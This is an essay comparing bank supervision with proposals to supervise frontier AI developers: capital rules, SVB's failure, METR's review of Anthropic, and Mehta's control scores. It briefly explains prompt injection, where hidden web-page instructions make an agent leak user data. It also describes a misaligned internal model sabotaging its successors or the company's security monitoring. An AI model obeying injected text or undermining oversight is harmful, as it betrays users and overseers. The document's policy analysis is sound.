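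The bank could return to 7% by selling new shares worth 25. Otherwise it would have to cut its risk-weighted assets from 600 to about 243, mostly by selling loans or refusing to renew them. One bank might manage this, but if every bank tried it at once, businesses would struggle to borrow and the market price of loans would fall, causing more losses. The buffer exists partly to prevent this, since a bank can use it up without breaching the minimum.

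Risk weights can be wrong, and banks have an incentive to look for assets whose weights are too low. Basel III therefore adds a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets regardless of their risk. Kress (2026), in *Courting Crisis*, describes the risk-based rule as more precise and the leverage ratio as harder to game.

### Surcharges, liquidity and stress tests

The eight largest American banks must hold additional capital because their failure would do more damage than that of other banks. The Fed's reasoning resembles the FAA's rule that worse failures must be rarer. The Fed multiplies the chance that a bank fails by the harm its failure would do to the economy, and tries to make the result the same for a giant bank as for an ordinary large one, so a bank whose failure would be five times as harmful should be a fifth as likely to fail.

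Capital protects a bank against losses, but it doesn't ensure that the bank has cash when customers want it. Basel III therefore introduced the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. For most uninsured deposits from ordinary companies, banks must assume that customers will withdraw 40% in that time. Another ratio requires banks to have stable funding for assets they could not sell quickly.

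The Fed began stress tests in 2009, when it estimated how 19 large banks would cope with a deeper recession and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. In the 2025 test, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third. The Fed runs each bank's loans and investments through its models and uses the result to set a buffer for that bank:

Stress buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest ratio in the test + a year's planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets

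The stress buffer replaces the standard buffer but cannot be lower than 2.5%. If a bank's capital ratio starts at 12% and falls to 8.5% in the stress test, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5%, its buffer is 3.5% plus 0.5%, or 4%. Adding the 4.5% minimum gives 8.5%, so the bank in the worked example would need 51 of equity instead of 42. Under the requirements the Federal Reserve (2025) announced that August, JPMorgan Chase needed 11.5%, made up of the 4.5% minimum, a 2.5% stress buffer and a 4.5% surcharge.

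A stress test can miss a danger that is not in its scenario. In 2022 the Fed tested banks against a recession with interest rates near zero, just as actual rates began their fastest rise in decades.

### Living wills and watching the whole system

Lehman Brothers consisted of about 3,000 legal entities and had no workable plan for winding them up. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required large American banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills", that explain how they could go bankrupt without a public rescue. In 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks. A bank that fails to correct its plan can face higher capital requirements, limits on growth and eventually an order to sell parts of its business. The largest banks must also issue long-term bonds whose holders bear losses once the shareholders' money has gone. No American bank of that size has failed since,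 so these plans are untested.

Macroprudential regulation deals with risks that build up across the whole financial system, such as many banks lending against the same overpriced property. In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of the main regulators, does this job. It can put a company that is not a bank under Fed supervision if the company's failure would threaten the system. The council did this to four companies, but the insurer MetLife got the decision against it overturned in court in 2016, and the council released the last of the other three in 2018. In Britain, the Bank of England can raise every bank's capital buffer during a boom and lower it in a downturn, as it did in March 2020.

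### How supervision differs from rules

Capital rules apply to every bank of a given kind, while supervisors assess whether the managers of a particular bank understand the risks they are taking. The Fed assigns a team to each large bank, and in 2014 the teams for the eight largest had 15 to 20 people each. Team members read the bank's internal reports, meet its executives throughout the year and examine particular subjects in detail, such as its interest rate models. Supervisors also examine the same subject at several banks to find out which are doing worse than the others. Much of this work is conversation. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Thomas Eisenbach and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a supervisor asking, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

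When supervisors find a problem, they can issue a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". They also rate each bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). If a bank does not improve, they can negotiate a private agreement or issue a formal order. In 2018, after Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Fed barred it from growing until it improved its management. The Fed lifted the limit in 2025.

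Bank supervisors keep their findings and ratings confidential, partly because news of a bad rating could start a run on the bank. Confidentiality also encourages executives to speak openly, but it means outsiders usually cannot judge the supervisors' work until a bank has failed.

### Stronger banks and the test of 2020

After the crisis, the largest American banks raised their common equity from low single digits to about 13% of risk-weighted assets, according to Kress. With 13%, or 78, the bank in the worked example could lose 25 and still have 8.8%, which is above its whole requirement.

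In March 2020 companies drew huge sums from their credit lines as the pandemic spread. *Banks as Lenders of First Resort* (Lei Li, Philip Strahan and Song Zhang, 2020) found that banks could meet this demand because they had strong capital and were receiving money from depositors and the Fed. No large American bank failed. This was encouraging but not a clean test of the new rules, because enormous government support for households and businesses also prevented many defaults. The Fed had to rescue money-market funds, which did not have to hold bank-like capital, just as it had in 2008.

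### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and the investors who funded them. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021 as its customers deposited the money they had raised. Most of these deposits exceeded the $250,000 limit on deposit insurance. SVB put much of the money into long-term bonds that were almost certain to be repaid but lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

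SVB reported a common equity ratio of about 12% at the end of 2022. But it had unrealised losses of about $15 billion, nearly as much as its equity, on bonds that it said it would hold until they matured. Accounting rules let it value these bonds at what it had paid, so the losses did not reduce its reported capital. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and SVB expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, for a total of about 85% of its deposits. Regulators closed it that day. By comparison, customers withdrew $19 billion from Washington Mutual over 16 days in 2008.

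The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision that April. It blamed SVB's directors and managers first, but found that supervisors had known about many of the bank's weaknesses. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In November 2021, 16 months before the failure, supervisors had issued six findings on how SVB planned for withdrawals. From July 2022 SVB repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could meet withdrawals, and its managers responded partly by making the tests' assumptions less cautious. Supervisors still rated its liquidity as satisfactory in August 2022.

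Several things slowed the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). In 2018 the Fed had raised the threshold for its stricter form of supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion of assets, which delayed that supervision for SVB by at least three years. Supervisors spent fewer hours on the bank from 2017 to 2019, even as it grew. When a larger team took over in 2021, it hesitated to lower ratings that its predecessors had just confirmed. Staff told the reviewers they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Supervisors spent more than seven months drafting a private agreement that would have required SVB to correct its problems, and the bank failed before they could deliver it.

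Michael Barr, the Fed official who oversaw the review, concluded that supervisors should act sooner and more forcefully. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded him as the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025, thinks they were concentrating on the wrong things. In a speech, she said that "more findings do not equal better supervision". The Fed's list of the 31 findings gives her some support, since about half concerned computer systems, data or suppliers, and only seven concerned liquidity or interest rates. But supervisors had issued six of those seven well over a year before the bank failed, so better priorities would not have been enough without quicker action.

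Fixed rules would not necessarily have saved SVB either. According to the Federal Reserve's review, stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient. A liquidity rule based on losing 40% of certain deposits in a month gives limited protection against losing 85% of all deposits in two days. The government guaranteed all of SVB's deposits, including the uninsured ones, because it feared customers would pull their money from other banks. It recovered the cost from the banking industry.

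### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse failed nine days after SVB, although its common equity ratio had been 14.1% at the end of 2022. After years of scandals and losses at the bank, customers withdrew more than 100 billion Swiss francs in the last three months of that year. FINMA, the Swiss regulator, later reported that it had inspected the bank 108 times from 2018 to 2022 and recorded 382 points requiring action, 113 of which it rated as high or critical risks. It said its powers had not been strong enough to make the bank change, and asked for authority to fine banks and hold individual managers responsible.

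Switzerland had a plan for winding up Credit Suisse but did not use it, because officials thought doing so could spread panic to other banks. Instead they arranged for UBS to buy it for 3 billion francs, with emergency loans from the central bank and a government guarantee. This protected depositors but was the kind of rescue that living wills were supposed to make unnecessary. It also combined two large Swiss banks into an even larger one.

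### Costs and lending outside banks

Higher capital can make loans more expensive because shareholders usually expect a higher return than depositors and lenders. In *An Assessment of the Long-Term Economic Impact of Stronger Capital and Liquidity Requirements* (2010), the Basel Committee estimated that each additional percentage point of capital would reduce national output by about 0.09%. Its middle estimate of the total cost of a banking crisis was 63% of a year's output. On these figures, an extra point is worth its cost if it reduces the annual chance of a crisis by more than about 0.14 percentage points (0.09 ÷ 63), which is equivalent to one fewer crisis every 700 years.

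If crises do less lasting damage, an extra percentage point of capital must prevent more of them to be worthwhile. At the committee's lowest estimate of the damage, 19% of a year's output, it would have to prevent about one crisis every 210 years. Extra capital also becomes less useful as banks get safer. Kress cites estimates of the best capital ratio as high as 31%, while American regulators consider 12.9% within the optimal range.

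In 2011 European regulators told some large banks to raise their capital ratios quickly. Reint Gropp and colleagues found in *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (2019) that these banks reduced their risk-weighted assets instead of raising equity. The banks lent less, and companies that depended on them grew more slowly.

Borrowers can also turn to lenders that do not face the same rules. Bowman (2026), in *Supervision and regulation*, told Congress that banks' share of American mortgage lending fell from about 60% in 2008 to around 35% in 2023. Greg Buchak and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, compared parts of the country where banks faced different amounts of regulatory pressure. They attributed about 60% of the growth of non-bank mortgage lenders from 2007 to 2015 to regulation and about 30% to technology.

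Kress replies that banks' share of all credit to households and businesses rose from 2011 to 2016, while regulators were raising capital requirements. Both accounts can be true, because banks may retreat from mortgages while expanding elsewhere. The risk that lending will move to non-banks seems real, but it depends on the market. Such a move may be harmless if the new lenders borrow less than banks do and can fail without hurting anyone else. But Bowman notes that banks' lending to non-bank financial firms has grown rapidly, so losses at those firms could still reach the banks. Kress would extend regulation to non-bank lenders wherever they add to the danger, whereas Bowman wants to change the banks' rules so that they discourage lending less.

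### American rules in 2026

The United States is now relaxing several of these requirements. In 2023 Barr proposed raising capital requirements for the biggest banks by 19%, then reduced the proposed increase to 9% in 2024, as Banking Dive reported, but regulators adopted neither version. They instead lowered the leverage requirement for the largest banks, and in March 2026 proposed three further changes to capital rules. Together with planned changes to the stress tests, these proposals would reduce required common equity by 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for large regional banks and 7.8% for smaller ones. These are percentages of the existing requirement, so a 4.8% cut would lower a requirement of 11.5% to about 10.9%.

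Estimates of the total reduction differ widely. A Fed official put it at $20 billion to $21 billion, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*, while Kress gives $88 billion for the largest banks alone. The official's figure is smaller partly because it leaves out the changes to stress tests and the leverage ratio. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) called the overall decrease modest and said capital would remain substantially higher than before the crisis.

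Barr voted against all three bank capital proposals (*Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, 2026). He objected particularly to a $33 billion cut in the surcharge for the largest banks. Part of the cut comes from giving less weight to short-term funding, even though the banks' reliance on such funding rose from about 30% to 40% of risk-weighted assets between 2016 and 2024. He also noted that the Fed had cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%.

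One proposed change does respond to SVB's failure. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would phase in, over five years, a requirement that large regional banks count unrealised losses on some bonds. But banks could still leave out losses on bonds they say they will hold to maturity, and SVB's largest unrealised losses were on bonds of this kind.

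The Fed voted 6–1 on 30 September 2026 to change the stress tests (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). It will average results over two years and ask for public comments on its models and scenarios every year. The comment process should help outsiders find mistakes, but it will also help banks choose investments whose risks the models underestimate. The other capital changes were not final on 1 December, when Bowman told Congress that the Fed expected to finish them shortly (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026).

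### Losses in money

Bank regulators have argued for decades over the right amount of capital, but they agree on what to measure. A defaulted mortgage, a bad trade and a fine all reduce a bank's equity, so officials can add up the losses and compare the total with a fixed limit. Silicon Valley Bank's hidden losses were an accounting failure, and anyone could have estimated them from the market prices of the bonds it held.

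Regulators also have long records of past financial crises. In *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor (2012) used data from 14 countries between 1870 and 2008 to show that rapid growth in lending helps to predict these crises. The Fed can use such records to base its scenarios on past recessions and falls in house prices, though it cannot tell from them when the next crisis will come.

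Most usefully, capital can absorb losses that nobody predicted. The bank in the worked example can lose 25 to careless lending, a dishonest trader or a cyberattack and still repay its depositors, as long as they do not all demand their money at once. Its regulator has to estimate how large a loss might be, but does not have to predict its cause.

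## Proposals to supervise AI companies like banks

Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier AI developer is more like a bank than a drug company. After a drug company ships a batch of pills, it can seldom do anything to make them more dangerous. A bank deals with its customers continuously, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators therefore approve drugs individually but supervise each bank as a whole, and Ball and Ramakrishnan want lawmakers to treat AI developers like banks.

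The comparison with banks works well for models that run on the developer's own servers. Such a model may pass every test before release and still be vulnerable to an attack invented a month later. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions on a web page, and an AI agent that reads the page follows them and reveals its user's private data. Whether this happens to a handful of people or to millions depends on how quickly the developer notices and responds. An open-weight model is closer to a pill that has already been sold, because what the developer does later has little effect on the copies other people hold.

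An official who certified each AI model separately could miss several dangers, some of which do not come from a model at all. A foreign government might steal a secret training method and build powerful models of its own. A developer might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee that was supposed to prevent this. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a skilled agent that lacks information about pathogens and the other is a weak model trained on secret data about them.

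Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced, broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and don't specify what duties covered companies would have. The main advantage of a spending threshold is that the list of companies above it changes far more slowly than the list of leading models. A legislator with no technical training can also follow that list. But spending is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a worse one as training gets cheaper.

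### What compute thresholds miss

California's SB 1047 used training computation to identify the most capable models. In September 2024, the same month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. Giving o1 more time to work on a question reliably improved its answers on many tasks, so its ability depended partly on computation after training. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

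Evidence from inside a leading developer now supports this criticism. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 1047 and *Certified Safe* both set their thresholds at 10^26, so both would have exempted most of these models. Kaplan added that outsiders had usually overestimated the computation behind Claude models, so a regulator who relied on public estimates would have misjudged which models met the threshold.

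Deciding which computation to count is also difficult. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model, another 1 × 10^25 on failed training that had to be repeated, and 2 × 10^25 running older models to write practice material for the new one. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 if everything counts, which is over the threshold, and 8 × 10^25 if only the successful run counts. Two states could count differently, and a developer could arrange its work to stay just below the threshold. The problem gets worse if a regulated model produces a more efficient design, because its successor may then need too little computation to reach the threshold.

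Instead of setting a compute threshold, lawmakers could regulate any model with a dangerous ability, such as a strong tendency to deceive people. But developers would then have a reason not to look for that ability, since finding it would bring them under the law. A threshold based on spending doesn't create this incentive. A low compute threshold could still be useful as one condition among several, and Anthropic's framework uses its threshold of 10^25 operations this way.

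### Information and discretion

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes supervising these companies the way banks are supervised, with officials having a right to information and discretion over how to act on it. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Lawmakers could replace the compute threshold with a spending threshold without changing the rest of his scheme.

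Supervisors would receive regular reports on a developer's work, safety measures and test results. They could ask for more detail on anything that worried them, read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at every level. At first they might only pass on good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence.

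Wills thinks supervision suits AI because many of the worst risks are still speculative. Officials could learn about them from inside the companies without first writing detailed rules that might be wrong or soon out of date. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets three conditions for supervising any industry: no other kind of regulation can do the job, the goal is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal. AI most plausibly meets the second condition. The third is harder to establish, because supervisors could have full access to a developer and still not know how to recognise a dangerous model.

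### A team for each company

The most intensive form of supervision assigns a permanent team to each company and collects information between examinations. Large banks send the Fed daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the team also holds meetings and conducts detailed examinations. A team supervising an AI developer might receive regular summaries of what the developer's internal monitoring had flagged, meet its safety staff every week or two, and occasionally repeat a safety test that had a surprising result. It could also ask for records of a model's reasoning, or for a version of the model without its safeguards.

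Supervising AI companies like banks would take few people by the standards of other regulators. The Fed had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest banks, or 120 to 160 people in total. If three to six American companies are working at the frontier of AI, teams of the same size would need 45 to 120 people. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten such companies, which would raise the maximum to 200. That is still far below the more than 1,000 specialists at the FAA. Officials could charge the developers for the cost of supervision, as bank regulators commonly do with banks.

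The teams would not have to work in the developers' offices all year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors permanently at power plants because so much of the danger there is physical, while British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices. AI supervisors could also review reports and conduct interviews from their own offices, but they should probably test a model's internal workings on the developer's premises. Otherwise the regulator would need its own copy of the weights, which would give thieves a second place to steal them from.

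### Models at work before their release

Supervision could also cover the period before a model's release, when its developer may already be using it to write code, run experiments and watch for intruders. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that companies often use their most capable models internally first, and that product laws mostly apply only at release.

A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could do harm before it is released to customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a misaligned model that helps to train its successors or to monitor the company's own security. By the time evaluators received a successor, the misaligned model could already have damaged it. A thief could also steal the model in the months before release. Ordinary commercial use inside the company can be risky too, for example if the developer uses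 a powerful model to trade on financial markets.

Requiring approval before training, as in *Certified Safe*, would address part of this, but the approval would depend on predictions about a model that did not exist yet. A supervisor could find out what the model was doing once it existed. Wills adds that supervisors would learn of new abilities while only the company knew about them.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

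Anthropic has voluntarily tried something close to a bank examination. The examiner was METR, a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and had already examined the company's work several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with too few responses. In September, METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) followed in October, and METR's much deeper *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November.

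| Published in 2026 | What METR could examine | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Mainly information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, plus ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit it before METR signed off |
| 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| 5 November | Internal data and staff interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

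According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied records of benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the company's own use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

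METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement, 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

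Access to unreleased models mattered a great deal for judging whether AI progress had sped up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models ruled out that argument. This is good evidence for Wills's claim that supervisors could learn things about AI development that outsiders can't.

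METR also saw how Anthropic's private risk report differed from the public one. In the public version that August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. One of its indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than Anthropic's own analysis.

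Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI accelerates progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

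Readers could not check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since publishing the evidence might have sped up the process that worried METR. But the redactions leave the public relying on a small organisation that Anthropic chose to give access. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

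The study fell well short of supervision in other ways. METR put in about half a year's work for one person, while a Fed team of 15 to 20 people works full-time on a single bank. METR also could not require Anthropic to hand over documents or make changes. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff. That would give evaluators more of the information a supervisor needs, but none of the authority. Granting that authority would take a law, such as the draft bill in Congress that would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

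### An early-warning system for the whole sector

Pranav Mehta borrows from macroprudential regulation because even a good team at each company could overlook a danger building up across all of them. For example, if someone finds a new way past the safeguards of one developer's internal agents, it may also work on other developers' agents that were built similarly, before any company has finished its own review.

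The first of his two layers is a system for reporting and response. Developers' testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities, signs that a model was escaping control, thefts and other security failures, and hidden flaws in a model's goals. A government coordinator would rank the reports by severity and pass each to a specialist group on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group would have agreed in advance on responses, such as cutting a model off from the network. The coordinator would also look for patterns, such as the same jailbreak working at two companies within one reporting period.

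In the United States, Mehta would have the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive reports and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation do the technical work. Neither can compel developers to report, so he proposes starting with a voluntary pilot.

The second layer uses three scores to decide how tightly a developer must control each internal model. The first estimates how much damage the model could do if it were misaligned:

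Compute at risk = C × A × R

*C* is the effective computation used in training. *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. Mehta gives the example of an internal research agent with a *C* of 3 × 10^26, an *A* of 0.70 and an *R* of 0.15. The product of the three is 3.15 × 10^25. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so *A* might be as high as 0.85 and *R* as high as 0.25. The coordinator uses these upper values and gets 6.4 × 10^25, which puts the model in the strictest class, for values above 5 × 10^25. A developer that discloses less can therefore have its model put in a stricter class.

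The second score counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, but gives less weight to testers who depend on the developer or have limited access.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
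| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest class requires 1,000 hours, so the developer is 412 short. The government institute would need 1,030 more hours to make up the difference with its present access to the model, but only 412 with full access. The formula therefore gives the developer a reason to open its systems to independent testers, which is probably the scheme's best feature.

The third score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers attack it or put it in unfamiliar situations. The agent scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. Because it does poorly on all three scores, it can no longer change the company's production software, and the developer can't give it more users or tools, until an independent audit.

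Mehta also adapts the capital buffers that central banks raise during a lending boom. His version would tighten controls when AI abilities were growing quickly across the industry and relax them in slower periods. An index would show when growth was unusually fast. The coordinator would not have to follow the index, but would have to explain its response publicly.

The scores have weaknesses that a pilot would need to address. All the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested whether models that score badly do more harm. The first score begins with training computation, so a dangerous model trained by efficient methods could look safe unless *C* accounted for those methods accurately. Because *A* measures autonomy relative to the industry leader, it would stay the same if every developer gave its agents twice as much freedom at once, even though the whole industry would have become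 riskier. A macroprudential rule should detect this kind of shared build-up. Mehta's index includes other measurements, such as tests for dangerous abilities, which might detect it.

Developers would also try to improve their scores without reducing the risk, as banks did with risk weights. The Basel Committee responded by limiting how far a bank's own models could lower its risk-weighted assets, which must now be at least 72.5% of the standard method's figure. Mehta would similarly require developers to publish a score calculated from standard tables beside their own, and would let auditors check both.

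### Capital against misalignment

Mehta's "buffers" are precautions, because they make an accident less likely but do not absorb its cost. A proposal closer to bank rules would make developers set money aside in proportion to the risk that their models are misaligned. In one version, a developer would reserve 1% to 3% of its revenue from a narrow system whose outputs it could formally verify, 5% to 10% for a general model that had passed outside tests, and 20% to 35% or more for a highly capable model whose reasoning nobody could check. Investors would see the cost in the company's profits and press it to build models that were easier to verify.

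Requiring AI developers to set money aside against accidents imitates bank capital requirements, but a bank can lend its capital out. The money set aside is more like a builder's security deposit. An AI developer funded almost entirely by shareholders would easily meet a true capital requirement, however dangerous its models were.

A deposit would still ensure that victims of a defective chatbot or a failed agent had something to collect, which addresses part of Ramakrishnan's worry about developers that could not pay for the harm they caused. But it would cover very little of the harm from a catastrophe. At the 35% rate, a developer with $10 billion of revenue from its riskiest kind of model would hold at most $3.5 billion. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it weighs safety rules. At that value, the deposit would cover fewer than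 270 deaths, while an engineered pandemic could kill millions.

A more fundamental problem is that money cannot make up for some of the harm AI could cause, as it can for a bank's losses. If a borrower defaults, shareholders' money replaces what the bank lost and its depositors are no worse off. Compensation would not do the same for the survivors of a biological attack. Officials would also have to determine how misaligned each model was before they could set the reserve percentage.

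### The missing ratio

A bank's equity is the difference between what it owns and what it owes, so an auditor can check the figure against the accounts. AI developers keep no comparable record of safety. Mehta concedes this, and adds that markets do not continually price the danger a developer poses as they do a bank's shares and bonds.

The closest thing to a common measure may be pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures. He suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures. Loss is a good guide to a model's ability after that stage, but it does not reflect the later training that teaches a model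 to write code or refuse requests. A limit on loss is also more like a speed limit than a capital ratio, because loss measures ability, and two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how safely they behave.

AI also lacks equivalents of the arrangements for dealing with a bank that has run out of capital. A central bank can lend to a failing bank, and Mehta notes that no authority has an equivalent remedy for a misaligned system that has spread. His version of a living will is a plan for shutting down a dangerous model. Such a plan could work for a model on the developer's own servers, and might reveal in advance which hospitals or government offices depend on it. But regulators can wind up a bank only because courts and other banks recognise who owns its assets. Someone with a stolen copy of a model can keep running it whatever a court decides, even if the developer goes out of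 business.

Even in an orderly bankruptcy, someone would have to guard an AI company's model weights. The company's living will should therefore specify who would take charge of them and prevent creditors from selling them to the highest bidder.

### Whether missing measures favour discretion

Supporters of supervision argue that if nobody knows how to measure a model's safety, lawmakers should be especially reluctant to write a fixed safety threshold into law. They say an official with discretion can use several imperfect indicators and change them as researchers learn more. They add that fixed reports are easier to manipulate because a company knows exactly what the regulator will look at, whereas a supervisor can ask unexpected questions.

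The argument for supervising AI companies like banks is a good reason to give officials access to information, but a weaker reason to leave every decision to their judgement. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had capital ratios, liquidity tests and decades of experience with failed banks, and they still acted too slowly on problems they had identified. An AI supervisor with less evidence would find it even harder to justify delaying a profitable model, and the developer's lawyers would challenge the delay if the company had broken no rule. AI can also change within weeks, which leaves less time for the negotiations that bank supervisors rely on.

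Under Mehta's proposal, a model that crossed a pre-agreed line in a test for dangerous abilities would immediately face tighter controls, and the coordinator would use its judgement about everything else. This would limit the damage from hesitant officials, but only for dangers the tests cover.

### Capture, pay and secrecy

Supervisors who work closely with one company may come to favour it. Wills thinks this is a particular risk for AI because developers can pay much more than governments. An official who hopes for a job at the company may avoid offending it. Others may adopt its view of the world after years of meetings with people they admire. Supervision is more vulnerable to this than a fixed rule is, because a lenient supervisor can quietly allow what would otherwise require a public change in the law.

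Regulators of banks and nuclear plants have developed several ways to keep supervisors from favouring the companies they oversee. They can reassign supervisors to a different company every few years, make them wait before taking a job in the industry, and have other officials review their work. They can also examine one subject, such as protection against theft, at every company at once, which makes it easier to see when one team has been too lenient. But with only a handful of frontier AI developers, regulators would have few other companies to reassign supervisors to, and nearly all the experts would have worked for one of the developers or want to.

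Governments can also abuse these powers. Mehta warns that officials could use safety reports for surveillance, demand secret access to models or punish a company that had fallen out of favour. In the case of Fable 5, officials and Anthropic have already disagreed about how serious a jailbreak must be to justify keeping a model offline. Mehta would limit by law how officials could use the information, let companies challenge important decisions in court, and make the whole system expire unless legislators renewed it.

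Secrecy makes both kinds of abuse harder to detect. AI developers have no depositors who might start a run, so one reason for keeping bank ratings confidential does not apply to them. Supervisors would still have to protect trade secrets and details of unfixed security flaws, but they could publish how many serious findings each developer has received and how long it took to correct them.

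## Proposals for an industry-funded AI regulator on the FINRA model

Government officials who supervised AI developers would earn far less than the engineers they questioned. One solution is to make the industry fund a private regulator that can match its salaries. American stockbrokers have worked under this kind of regulator since the 1930s, and in 2026 several people proposed one for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency. It operates under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American securities markets.

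### How FINRA works

William Gruver, a retired partner at Goldman Sachs, recounts in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (2026) that two senators urged President Franklin Roosevelt to nationalise the banks during the Great Depression, and he refused. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 instead let much of the financial industry police itself under the SEC's supervision. FINRA was formed in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its members. FINRA says it oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 individuals.

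Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA and pay its fees. FINRA drafts the rules, but the SEC must approve most of them and can add or delete rules itself. Congress gave the SEC much of this control in 1975, after gaps in self-regulation had become clear. William O. Douglas, who led the SEC in the late 1930s, had wanted the government to hold its power in reserve in case the industry failed to police itself. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, writes that the SEC has since moved from that reserve role to direct involvement.

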